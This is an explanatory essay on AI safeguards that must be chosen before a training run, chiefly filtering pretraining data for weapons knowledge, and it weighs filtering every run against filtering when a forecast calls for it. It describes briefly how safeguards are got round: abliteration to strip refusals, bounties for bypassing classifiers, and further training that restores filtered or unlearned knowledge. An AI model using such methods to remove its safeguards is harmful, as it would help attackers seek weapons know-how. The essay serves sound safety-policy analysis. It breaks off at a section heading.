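# AI safeguards that must be chosen before a training run begins

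## How a model is trained and which safeguards each stage fixes

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, from a very large amount of text. Developers train such models in stages over weeks or months, and each stage starts from the result of the one before. They also build in safeguards against misuse, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Many safeguards work on the finished model, and developers can add or improve them late. A few work on the training text itself, so developers must choose them before training begins, when nobody can yet measure what the model will be able to do.

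A model stores everything it learns in its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step. No single number holds a single fact, so a developer cannot look up a subject in the weights and delete it. The order of the training stages is therefore important for safety.

### From raw text to a finished model

Most companies keep the details of their training private. Two developers give a fuller view by releasing their data and code along with their models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Commercial laboratories may differ in the details.

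Developers begin by collecting text, which they measure in tokens (words or fragments of words). *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a corpus of 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and general knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues drew a mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion. A growing share of the text is synthetic, meaning that other models wrote or rewrote it. The K2 Team produced roughly 10 trillion tokens this way.

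At this point the model has learned nothing, and a developer can change any part of the collection by processing it again. Developers can therefore use data filtering, which means finding and removing text on a hazardous subject before the model trains on it. *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes one such filter. A program searched each document for about 6,000 terms that are typical of writing on biological threats. It passed documents with fewer than two of the terms and sent the rest to a classifier, a small model that sorts texts into categories. The pipeline processed more than 400 million documents and added less than 1% to the total computation. Synthetic text complicates filtering a little. Moonshot AI's rewriting process checks that each new passage keeps the meaning of the original, so a hazardous article would keep its facts unless the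 filter ran first.

The next stage is the corpus freeze, after which the pretraining data no longer change. Even ordinary choices about the data rest on predictions. The K2 Team chose its mix of data by predicting a full-sized model's test scores, because small trial runs had proved a poor guide. Ettinger and colleagues ran their largest trials on models with one billion parameters, and warn that models trained with little computation can score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. A small trial run would probably be just as uninformative about dangerous abilities.

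Revising the corpus before training starts mainly delays the run. In November 2026, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the delay to work on security and improve its pretraining data, among other things. Mathur also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks substantial in a field where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

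A developer can change the training data partway through a run. The K2 Team changed the data mix of its largest model after 7 trillion of 15.1 trillion tokens and continued training from the same weights. A developer could add a new filter at such a point, but it would affect only the remaining text, because the weights keep what the model has already learned.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights. This repeats over trillions of tokens. The model gains most of its knowledge and its general command of language in this stage, which also uses most of the computing budget. During the run, the developer can still adjust settings, replace data that the model has not yet processed, or go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). The K2 Team saved a checkpoint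 about every 250 steps, or 8 billion tokens on its largest model, and rewound that model's run 40 times, mostly to escape sudden jumps in the training error. The longest rewind went back 4,217 steps out of 450,000.

Rewinding repairs a fault that began at a known step. Hazardous text is scattered through the whole corpus, so removing its influence this way means going back almost to the start. At Ettinger and colleagues' price of $2 per hour for each graphics processor, repeating the main pretraining run of their 32-billion-parameter model would cost about $2 million and take about six weeks. The K2 Team's largest model has more than ten times as many parameters.

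In mid-training, the model continues to learn in the same way from a smaller, more carefully selected dataset (100 billion tokens for Olmo 3 and about 1.9 trillion for K2-Horizon). It learns to handle long documents and reason through problems. It also gets its first substantial practice as an agent, using tools over many steps to complete a task. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) notes that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no examples of this.

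Accounts differ on whether mid-training also adds knowledge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says its purpose is to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, not to teach it new knowledge, but Ettinger and colleagues included general-knowledge questions and answers in their mid-training mix. For safety, it is better to assume that mid-training can add knowledge, because a batch of scientific papers could restore what a filter had removed from the pretraining corpus. EleutherAI therefore filtered both its 500 billion pretraining tokens and the 50 billion that followed. Undoing mid-training is comparatively cheap. The developer restarts from the last pretraining checkpoint, which would cost around $75,000 for the larger Olmo 3 model at the same rate.

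Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the results, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring results more likely. The K2 Team trained separate copies of its largest model for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged them into one model within minutes. A developer worried about one of these skills could leave that copy out of the merge, or go back to the mid-training checkpoint and choose other tasks. The longest RL run for Olmo 3 would cost about $225,000 at the same rate.

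How much a model gains from RL depends on its earlier training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites an experiment in which the same RL recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models but did not improve that of Llama models, and it attributes the difference to their mid-training data. This makes it harder to forecast a model's final abilities at corpus freeze, since they depend partly on stages that the developer may not have designed yet.

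Safety training uses similar methods to teach the model to refuse certain requests, often with written examples of good refusals. It changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Developers can repeat it with a modest amount of computing. For Olmo 3, searching for good settings in one round of training on written examples took about as much computing as mid-training.

Developers evaluate a model throughout the process, but the most important tests for misuse need a model that has been through the later stages and has access to tools. These tests give the developer its first direct measurement of what the model can do. By then, it can change only mid-training, RL, safety training and the systems around the model without great expense. After release, how much it can change depends on whether it publishes the weights.

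### Hazard thresholds

Developers compare evaluation results with hazard thresholds. A hazard threshold is a predefined level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage and then use them. For models at this level, Anthropic plans classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the protections, and stronger security for the weights.

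According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical, the company's highest cybersecurity level, if it can do either of two things. One is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. This wording may change, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is revising the framework that contains it.

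The same OpenAI statement shows how late such a measurement can come. On August 7, 2026, the company announced that after a few days of tests on Astra, a model still in development, it could not rule out the Critical level. It restricted the model's network access, isolated its test environments, extended monitoring and paused work that did not meet the new rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded on September 1 that Astra had crossed the threshold. The August measures contained or monitored the model but did not change what it had learned, and the same is true of the protections that Anthropic names for its biology threshold.

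### Safeguards on knowledge and safeguards on use

Data filtering limits what a model knows. EleutherAI argues that a model with no knowledge of a dangerous subject is unlikely to help even someone who has bypassed all its refusals. But EleutherAI's filtered models could still use hazardous text when a user supplied it in the prompt.

A post-hoc safeguard is a protection that the developer adds after training, and it usually limits how people can use knowledge that the model still has. Examples include refusal training, classifiers that check requests and answers, and the monitoring and banning of accounts. Unlearning does not fit neatly into either group, because the developer applies it to a trained model but aims to remove knowledge from the weights.

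### Open and closed weights

A model has closed weights if its developer keeps the trained parameters private. People use such a model through a website or a programming interface, and every request passes through the developer's computers. If the developer publishes the parameters, the model has open weights, and anyone can download, run and modify it.

A classifier is a separate program that runs on the developer's servers, reads the model's inputs and outputs, and stops dangerous exchanges. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model on a different computer, without this program. Even if the developer supplied the classifier with the weights, the user could leave it off. Microsoft and NVIDIA write in a joint paper, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally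 enforceable" once others hold the weights. Account bans also fail, because running downloaded weights requires no account with the developer.

With closed weights, a developer can keep working on its safeguards after release. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* mentions rewards the company offered between April and September 2026 to people who could get past its biological-weapons classifiers, and a developer can patch the weaknesses such a programme finds. Theft of the weights can end this advantage as completely as publishing them.

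Refusal training remains in a model's weights when they are released, but it gives little protection there. Users can remove it with a technique called abliteration, which suppresses the model's tendency to refuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counts more than 8,000 models listed under "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Further training can also weaken safeguards unintentionally, as EleutherAI found with ordinary encyclopedia text. Some developers also publish versions from before the later safety work, and users can start from those instead. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 as it was before post-training, and the K2 Team released checkpoints from every stage.

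The table lists the main safeguards by the last stage at which a developer can choose them. As the last column notes, someone who holds the weights can train the model further and may restore what filtering, RL choices or unlearning left out or removed.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Latest stage for choosing it | Does it survive publication of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the pretraining corpus | Knowledge | Corpus freeze | Yes, until enough further training restores the knowledge |
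| Filtering the mid-training data | Knowledge and skills | Start of mid-training | Yes, with the same limit |
| Leaving hazardous tasks out of RL | Skills | Start of RL | Yes, with the same limit |
| Unlearning | Knowledge | Before release; later if the weights stay closed | In part; it depends on how well the change resists further training |
| Refusal training | Behaviour | Before release; later if the weights stay closed | Only until a user removes it |
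| Classifiers on requests and answers | Use | Any time, if the weights stay closed | No |
| Account monitoring, bans and trusted-user access | Use | Any time, if the weights stay closed | No |
| Security against theft of the weights | Access | Before the first weights exist; a developer can strengthen it later | No, publication makes it pointless |

The safeguards that best survive the release of a model's weights are thus the ones a developer has to choose earliest. When a developer decides at corpus freeze whether to filter, it has to predict whether the finished model will cross a hazard threshold, which it can test only months later. A closed-weight developer that underestimates the model's dangerous capabilities and leaves the corpus unfiltered can still fall back on classifiers and bans, but an open-weight developer has to retrain, attempt unlearning or withhold the weights. A developer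 that overestimates those capabilities and filters may remove useful science from a model that would never have been dangerous.

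## The case for filtering every training run

Developers freeze the corpus before they can test the model, so one option is to remove text about biological, chemical and similar weapons from every pretraining corpus, without first trying to predict whether the model will become dangerous. The reasoning is that a small, certain loss now is worth accepting to avoid a large, uncertain one later.

The best-known support for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by researchers at EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The paper calls filtering a useful component of risk management for open-weight models. EleutherAI goes further in its own summary of the study, writing that removing worrying data from pretraining "should be the first step" in preventing dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing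 risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks the curation of training data as one of the two most important techniques for such models. The other is an audit in which testers receive the weights and try to modify the model. The report adds that future research could change this judgement.

Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models and publishes their weights, has since joined them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They call safeguards that act before the weights exist "uniquely durable", because a later user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. However, their framework covers only open models whose dangerous capabilities approach the frontier, and they recommend lighter measures for models well below it. EleutherAI's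 "first step" comes closest to a rule for every training run.

### The argument and the evidence that tests it

Put together, the supporters' reasons form this argument:

1. Filtering costs little compared with a training run.
2. A developer cannot add it later without repeating most of the run.
3. Nobody can recall published weights.
4. A forecast of the model's dangerous capabilities may be wrong.
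5. The developer should therefore filter without waiting for a forecast.

The conclusion also needs the filter to work, and to keep working after someone trains the model further. A simple formula shows how the parts fit together. Let *p* be the chance that an unfiltered model would turn out dangerous, *H* the harm that would follow, *r* the share of that harm that filtering would prevent, and *c* the full cost of filtering. Filtering is then worthwhile when

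*p* × *r* × *H* > *c*

A forecast is an estimate of *p*, the chance that a model will be dangerous. Supporters of a default filter believe that the cost of filtering, *c*, is so small, and the harm it would prevent, *H*, so large, that a better estimate of *p* would rarely change the decision. If *H* were a thousand times *c*, for example, filtering would be worthwhile whenever *p* exceeded one in a thousand.

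**Cost.** EleutherAI's filter added less than 1% to the total computation. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, which would cost roughly $5,800 at $2 per processor-hour. The percentage would be lower for a larger model trained on the same text, because extra parameters add computation to training but not to filtering. Building a good filter can cost more than running it. EleutherAI relied on labelled scientific papers from an earlier project, whose researchers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests.

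More accurate filters also cost more to run. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) that their most accurate classifier was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review by an international group of experts, lists high costs among the difficulties of filtering large datasets, along with errors, loss of data quality and the many languages of internet text. Shared filters could spread some of this cost across developers, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes them among its priorities for biological and chemical security. The largest part of *c* may be the useful knowledge that a filtered model lacks, which experiments can test by measuring the model's useful abilities.

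A developer that leaves the corpus unfiltered can get the same result later only by retraining from scratch. Unlearning is meant to avoid this, but Tse and colleagues warn that these methods have tended to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. In some cases, further training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid them. Research on retraining, unlearning and models designed for later removal of knowledge tests whether developers must decide on filtering before training, as does research on mid-training and RL. If a model acquires most of its dangerous ability in those later stages, the developer can still act after the corpus is frozen.

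A developer that keeps a model's weights private can publish them later, but it cannot recall them after publication. The UK AI Security Institute notes that withdrawing a model from download sites can still slow its spread.

This premise gives only limited support to filtering by default, because weights become impossible to recall only when the developer publishes them, which happens after testing. Z.AI, for example, let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. A developer could leave a corpus unfiltered, test the model and keep it private if the results were alarming. The premise therefore matters most when a developer has already committed to publishing, or when its tests might miss a danger. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release such models, which is some reason not to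 rely on developers' restraint. Cases in which a model proved more dangerous than its developer expected are the best test of how much the premise matters.

Developers have had trouble judging the dangerous capabilities of even finished models. According to EleutherAI's paper, Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. A forecast made when the training corpus is frozen rests on less evidence than either judgement.

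Forecasting is even harder for models with open weights. According to Tse and colleagues, a developer should judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it through further training, so the developer also has to predict what an attacker could achieve. Comparing earlier forecasts with later test results would show how serious the problem is. The examples from Anthropic and OpenAI involve models near the frontier. Forecasting is probably easier for a developer well behind the frontier, who can look at what older models of similar strength could do.

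Filtered models improved on questions related to biological weapons after hostile training, though they still scored below the unfiltered model, according to EleutherAI's summary of the study. Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute overstated this result when he said, in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". EleutherAI did not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, but hoped it would stop people who lack such data.

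Evidence from models that learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text is less encouraging. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that filtering worked well in open-weight protein models, but its effects did not necessarily survive further training. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that further training could in some cases quickly restore the excluded knowledge. These results are only indirect evidence about language models, but they lower confidence that *r* is high.

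Durability also depends on what the developer wants to remove. EleutherAI notes that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models that had seen it. Its researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but fails for general behaviour such as rudeness or willingness to obey harmful requests. If they are right, a default filter would make sense for weapons science but not for every kind of harmful text.

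### What developers say they filter

Several large developers say they filter harmful content out of their pretraining data. The UK AI Security Institute names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and EleutherAI's paper also cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. EleutherAI found that none of the developers it cites explained precisely what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed or how they measured success.

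According to the documentation for *gpt-oss*, a pair of open-weight models from 2025, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) content from GPT-4o, one of its closed models. This suggests that the filter is a standard part of OpenAI's process, although two examples do not show that every model goes through it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a related OpenAI paper, adds that the company roughly halved several biology datasets. Halving a dataset probably leaves much of its knowledge in place, since the same fact often appears in several documents.

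The table compares this with three more detailed accounts. The entry for Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, comes from *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

| Developer and model | What the developer removed | What it discloses about the method | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Harmful content, especially on biosecurity | Reuse of the GPT-4o filter; some biology datasets cut by about half | The model's remaining knowledge, including after further training |
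| Anthropic, experimental models | CBRN content | Six ways of detecting it, an adjustable threshold and test scores | The published results |
| Developers of Evo 2 | Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | The exact category of data | The model's remaining abilities, including after further training |
| EleutherAI, research models | Text related to biological threats | Code, training data and the share of documents removed | Filtered and unfiltered models side by side |

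Chen and colleagues describe an experiment, so their post does not show how Anthropic filtered the data for any model it released. In that experiment, a model's accuracy on weapons-related multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. EleutherAI publishes the most, but withholds the text its filter removed because that text, collected in one place, could help an attacker.

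Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can test it for hazardous knowledge. A low score does not prove that a filter worked, because the model may be too small or may have seen little biology. To tell which, researchers need to compare it with a model trained the same way on unfiltered data. EleutherAI released such a pair, but OpenAI has no obvious reason to train and publish an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss. Closed models are harder to check, because a refusal can look the same whether or not the model has the knowledge. When developers publish their training corpus, as the K2 Team and Ettinger and colleagues did, outsiders can check more directly by searching the text.

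Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, that companies are "incredibly secretive" and avoid discussing their pretraining data because of competition and copyright risks. The situation does not seem to have improved much. After O'Brien, the study's co-lead author, summarized it in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, one commenter had seen little about data filtering from developers of open models. The remark is informal, but it fits the pattern of brief public statements. As a result, nobody outside these companies can tell how common default filtering already is, or how well it works on the largest models.

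### Models that would never have been dangerous

The main objection to a default filter is that many of the models it affects could never have helped anyone build a weapon. Filtering them takes knowledge away from students, doctors and scientists without making anyone safer. Similarly, Tse and colleagues advise developers to compare an open model with the tools people already have. If the model only repeats what is cheap and available elsewhere, it adds little risk.

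OpenAI's open-weight release shows how hard it is to tell whether a precaution was necessary. According to the *gpt-oss model card*, the larger model stayed below OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, even after OpenAI trained it further as an attacker might. Filtering the training data may have kept it there, or the model may have been too weak to reach the threshold even without filtering. Outsiders cannot tell which without an unfiltered copy to compare. A developer that filters every run faces the same problem with every model that passes its tests.

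Supporters reply that the loss is small. EleutherAI's strictest filter removed more than 8% of pretraining documents, yet scores on most general tests barely changed. The researchers concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much, and they expect better filters to remove far less. In one version, they replaced some of the rejected documents with scientific text their classifier had approved, so the model still saw a similar amount of science. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes another improvement, removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. In its experiments, token filtering reduced unwanted abilities by the same amount and did less damage to useful ones.

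EleutherAI also proposes that the developer of a closed model could restore some of the filtered knowledge for trusted scientists by letting them connect the model to a restricted database. This would work because a filtered model can still use hazardous text that it receives in a prompt. For the same reason, filtering does not stop an attacker who has the right documents from supplying them to an open-weight model.

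The reply is fairly convincing for models that might be dangerous, because a modest loss of knowledge is easier to accept than an irreversible release. It is less convincing for models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous. EleutherAI tested models with 6.9 billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and acknowledges that its filters may have effects that standard tests miss. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed performance in chemistry and biology, so people who use models for science probably lose the most.

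The filter's adjustable threshold suggests a compromise. A developer could lightly filter every corpus, removing only the most clearly hazardous documents, and use a stricter filter when it expects a more capable model. It would need to forecast capabilities only to decide when to use the stricter filter.

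## The case for filtering when a forecast calls for it

Some people think a forecast should decide whether to filter at all, not only how strictly. They think a developer should adopt a burdensome safeguard only when it expects enough danger to justify the burden. For filtering, the developer would estimate before the corpus freeze how likely the finished model is to cross a hazard threshold, and filter if that chance is high enough.

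### Safeguards that follow the danger

The general idea comes from if-then commitments, which Karnofsky (2024) describes in detail in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. A developer commits that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay release or further development until certain protections are in place. In Karnofsky's example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could then deploy the model only where determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and would have to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. For models without the capability, the developer would pay for little beyond testing.

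Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about how soon such models will arrive can accept the same commitment, because those who expect them soon get protections soon and those who doubt they will ever arrive give up very little. A company can also plan around the commitment, for example by hiring security staff years before it expects to need them.

Several leading developers work in a similar way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to building sufficient safeguards before it deploys very capable models. Google DeepMind (2025) says its framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and reports that most use test results to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

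That is too late for filtering, though not for the protections in Karnofsky's example. He does suggest a buffer, so that protections begin when tests show a model approaching the dangerous capability. OpenAI did something similar in June 2025, when it announced stronger safeguards as its models neared its High threshold for biology. But tests on a finished model can only guide filtering for the next run, because the model has already learned from its training text. A developer whose current model tests just below a threshold has good reason to filter its successor's training data.

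METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, comes closer to what filtering needs. The developer uses scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation used in training, to estimate how much computation would take its models past a threshold. Once its models approach the frontier, the developer must also write a safety case before training a larger one. The safety case must show, with evidence, that the next model will not cross a threshold for which the developer lacks protections, and a third party must approve it. For chemical and biological weapons, however, the template lists only protections that a developer can add late, such as refusals, filters on requests and answers, and security for the weights. A developer could extend the procedure to training data by finishing the safety case before the corpus freeze and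 filtering the data if the case fails.

### A rule for deciding

How strong must the forecast be? The answer depends on five quantities, with costs and harm measured as percentages of the cost of the training run:

- *C* is the full cost of filtering, including any useful ability the model loses.
- *p* is the probability that the unfiltered model crosses the threshold.
- *e* is the share of the problem that filtering prevents.
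- *R* is the cost of repair after training, for example by retraining on a filtered corpus.
- *L* is the harm if nobody repairs the model.

*C*, *e* and *L* correspond to *c*, *r* and *H* in the formula for filtering every run. The new quantity is *R*.

Suppose the developer does not filter. With probability *p*, the model crosses the threshold, and the developer either pays *R* to repair it or accepts the harm *L*. If it counts harm to other people as a cost, it will choose the smaller of the two, written min(*R*, *L*). Its expected cost is therefore *p* × min(*R*, *L*). If it does filter, it pays *C* for certain and still faces the part of the problem that the filter fails to prevent. Filtering is cheaper when

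*C* + (1 − *e*) × *p* × min(*R*, *L*) < *p* × min(*R*, *L*)

which simplifies to

*C* < *p* × *e* × min(*R*, *L*)

The numbers in these examples are invented. Suppose filtering costs 2% of the run, repair costs 60%, *L* is larger than *R*, and *e* is 0.8. Filtering is then worthwhile once *p* exceeds 2 ÷ (0.8 × 60), or about 4%. If filtering costs 10% of the run, *p* must exceed about 21%.

Much of the disagreement with those who would filter every run comes from the term min(*R*, *L*). They argue that a large enough harm justifies filtering even when the danger is very unlikely. Here, increasing the harm beyond *R* doesn't strengthen the case for filtering, because the developer would repair the model instead. This assumes that the developer notices the danger and is willing to spend 60% of a training run on fixing it. If either assumption fails, *L* replaces min(*R*, *L*).

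The rule is also stricter than "when a forecast calls for it" suggests. With a trigger of 4%, a developer may leave the corpus unfiltered only if it is at least 96% sure that the model will stay below the threshold. Few developers near the frontier could honestly claim that much certainty months in advance. For them, when the filter is cheap, the rule leads to the same decision as filtering every run. The two policies differ when the model is clearly weak or the filter is expensive.

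**The cost of a false alarm.** Running a filter costs little, as EleutherAI showed, but the ability the model loses may matter more, though the loss need not be permanent. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could later teach the model the removed dual-use material (knowledge with both helpful and harmful uses) without retraining from scratch. The paper describes this as reasonably efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. If so, a developer can correct the mistake of filtering a harmless model more easily than the mistake of leaving a dangerous one unfiltered, which lowers *C* for a developer that is unsure of its forecast.

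A closed-weight developer can either retrain the model or add other protections, so *R* is the cost of the cheapest repair that works. *R* should include running costs, because some protections cost money for as long as the model is in use. For example, Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced as Astra neared the Critical cybersecurity threshold adds about 20% in computing overhead, though this monitoring addresses a different danger from biological weapons.

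Anthropic's experiment measured how far a filter lowered a model's test scores. The rule depends on how often a filter would keep a model below the threshold when it would otherwise have crossed, which is harder to measure. If the unfiltered model would be far above the threshold, a modest drop in ability leaves the filtered model above it too, and the developer must repair it anyway. O'Brien expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

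A more alarming forecast can therefore weaken the case for filtering. If repair costs 60% of the run, a developer can justify spending up to 14.4% of the run's cost on filtering for a model with *p* of 30% and *e* of 0.8. For a stronger model, with *p* of 90% and *e* of 0.1, the limit is 5.4%. The developer of the stronger model would do better to spend the money on other safeguards or reconsider the run.

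The rule also applies to the choice between light and strict filters. Suppose a light filter costs 1% of the run and has an *e* of 0.5, while a strict one costs 10% and has an *e* of 0.8. The light filter is worth using when *p* exceeds about 3%. Moving from light to strict costs another 9% of the run and raises *e* by only 0.3, so it is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds 50%. If the only alternative were no filter, the strict one would be worth using above 21%. Using a light filter on every corpus therefore makes it much less urgent to forecast exactly when a strict one is necessary.

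### What open weights change

Before release, an open-weight developer can still pay *R* for repair. Afterwards it cannot, so any new danger costs the full *L*. The probability therefore splits into two parts. Let *p*₁ be the chance that testing reveals the danger in time, and *p*₂ the chance that it appears only after publication. Filtering is worthwhile when

*C* < *e* × (*p*₁ × min(*R*, *L*) + *p*₂ × *L*)

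The second probability covers dangers that testing missed and dangers that other people create later. Karnofsky points out that a model may seem safe in tests and still show a dangerous capability when someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it more tools. In its template, METR asks developers to repeat their evaluations at least every six months, because methods for improving finished models keep advancing. An open-weight developer's forecast at the corpus freeze therefore has to cover everything that others may do with the model for as long as they use it.

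Open weights also reduce *e*, because users can put the missing knowledge back. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges this limit. This example therefore assumes that *e* is 0.4, that repair before release still costs 60% of the run, and that the harm is twenty times the cost of the run. If *p*₁ is 2% and *p*₂ is 1%, filtering is worth up to 0.4 × (0.02 × 60 + 0.01 × 2,000), or about 8.5% of the cost of the run. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance of a danger that appears after release. For a closed-weight developer with the same total risk of 3% and an *e* of 0.8, filtering is worth only about 1.4%, too little to justify even the 2% filter.

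The result depends heavily on *L*, which nobody can estimate well. If the harm were a hundred times the cost of the run, filtering would be worth about 40% of the run's cost to the open-weight developer. So for open models with any realistic chance of becoming dangerous, the forecast-based rule is often close to filtering by default.

### Absolute and relative triggers

The trigger so far has been absolute, meaning that the developer filters if it expects the model to reach a fixed level of capability. With a relative trigger, the developer filters only if it expects the model to exceed what people can already get elsewhere. The difference matters because *L* is the harm that this model adds. Tse and colleagues' advice to compare an open model with the tools people already have also supports a relative trigger.

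Industry frameworks often include this idea, usually under the name marginal risk. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says that safety frameworks are especially valuable for models that are more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred in some way to competitors' models. Meta's threshold, for instance, depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a particular threat. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, but promised to stay more protective than that developer.

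Anthropic has also moved away from a purely absolute standard, under which it promised to bring the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. It now separates the plans it will carry out alone from those it recommends for the whole industry. It reasons that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument against pausing, but a weaker one against filtering, because a filter that adds a few percent to the cost of a run would barely slow a company down.

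The example of a developer a few months behind the frontier shows how the triggers differ. This position is common. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Suppose such a developer plans to publish a model as capable as the leaders' models were six months earlier, when those models had already crossed a biology threshold.

| What others have released when the trailing developer publishes | Absolute trigger | Relative trigger |
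|---|---|---|
| Only closed models, with effective classifiers | Filter | Filter |
| An equally capable open model that lacks the hazardous knowledge | Filter | Filter |
| An equally capable open model that has the hazardous knowledge | Filter | Do not filter |

Under the absolute trigger, the decision is fairly easy. The trailing developer can predict fairly well from the leaders' test results what its own model will be able to do, so *p* is high. Being behind does not make the model safe. METR's lighter measures for trailing developers apply only to models that score below its example marks from early 2024, and a developer a few months behind the frontier in late 2026 would almost certainly exceed them. The disadvantage of filtering, shown in the last row of the table, is that the developer's users may lose useful biology while an attacker downloads the other model.

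The relative trigger avoids this waste but needs a second forecast. Because the developer has to choose months before release, it must predict which models other companies will have published by then and whether those companies will have filtered their training data. Two trailing developers could each leave their corpus unfiltered because each expects the other to publish first. The first to release would then introduce the danger that both had assumed would already exist.

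Even judging models that competitors have already released is hard. Williams and colleagues point out that a company may overestimate a rival's capabilities or underestimate its safeguards, and that a model's behaviour may not reveal measures its developer took before deployment. Filtering is one such measure. They also warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases in risk add up unnoticed. With a relative trigger, each unfiltered release raises the level that the next developer may match. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* also examines this danger. It distinguishes a baseline without modern AI, such as 2023 technology, from one that includes the riskiest models already available.

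A baseline with a fixed date prevents this gradual rise. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which compares a model's help with what a team could do using only the best models of 2023. A trailing developer could use a fixed baseline to estimate *p* and consider other models only when estimating *L*. It should count only models that anyone can already download when the corpus is frozen, and only after testing them for the hazardous knowledge. If it is unsure whether such a model exists, it is safer to assume that its own release would be the first.

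## The case for deciding after the model has been tested

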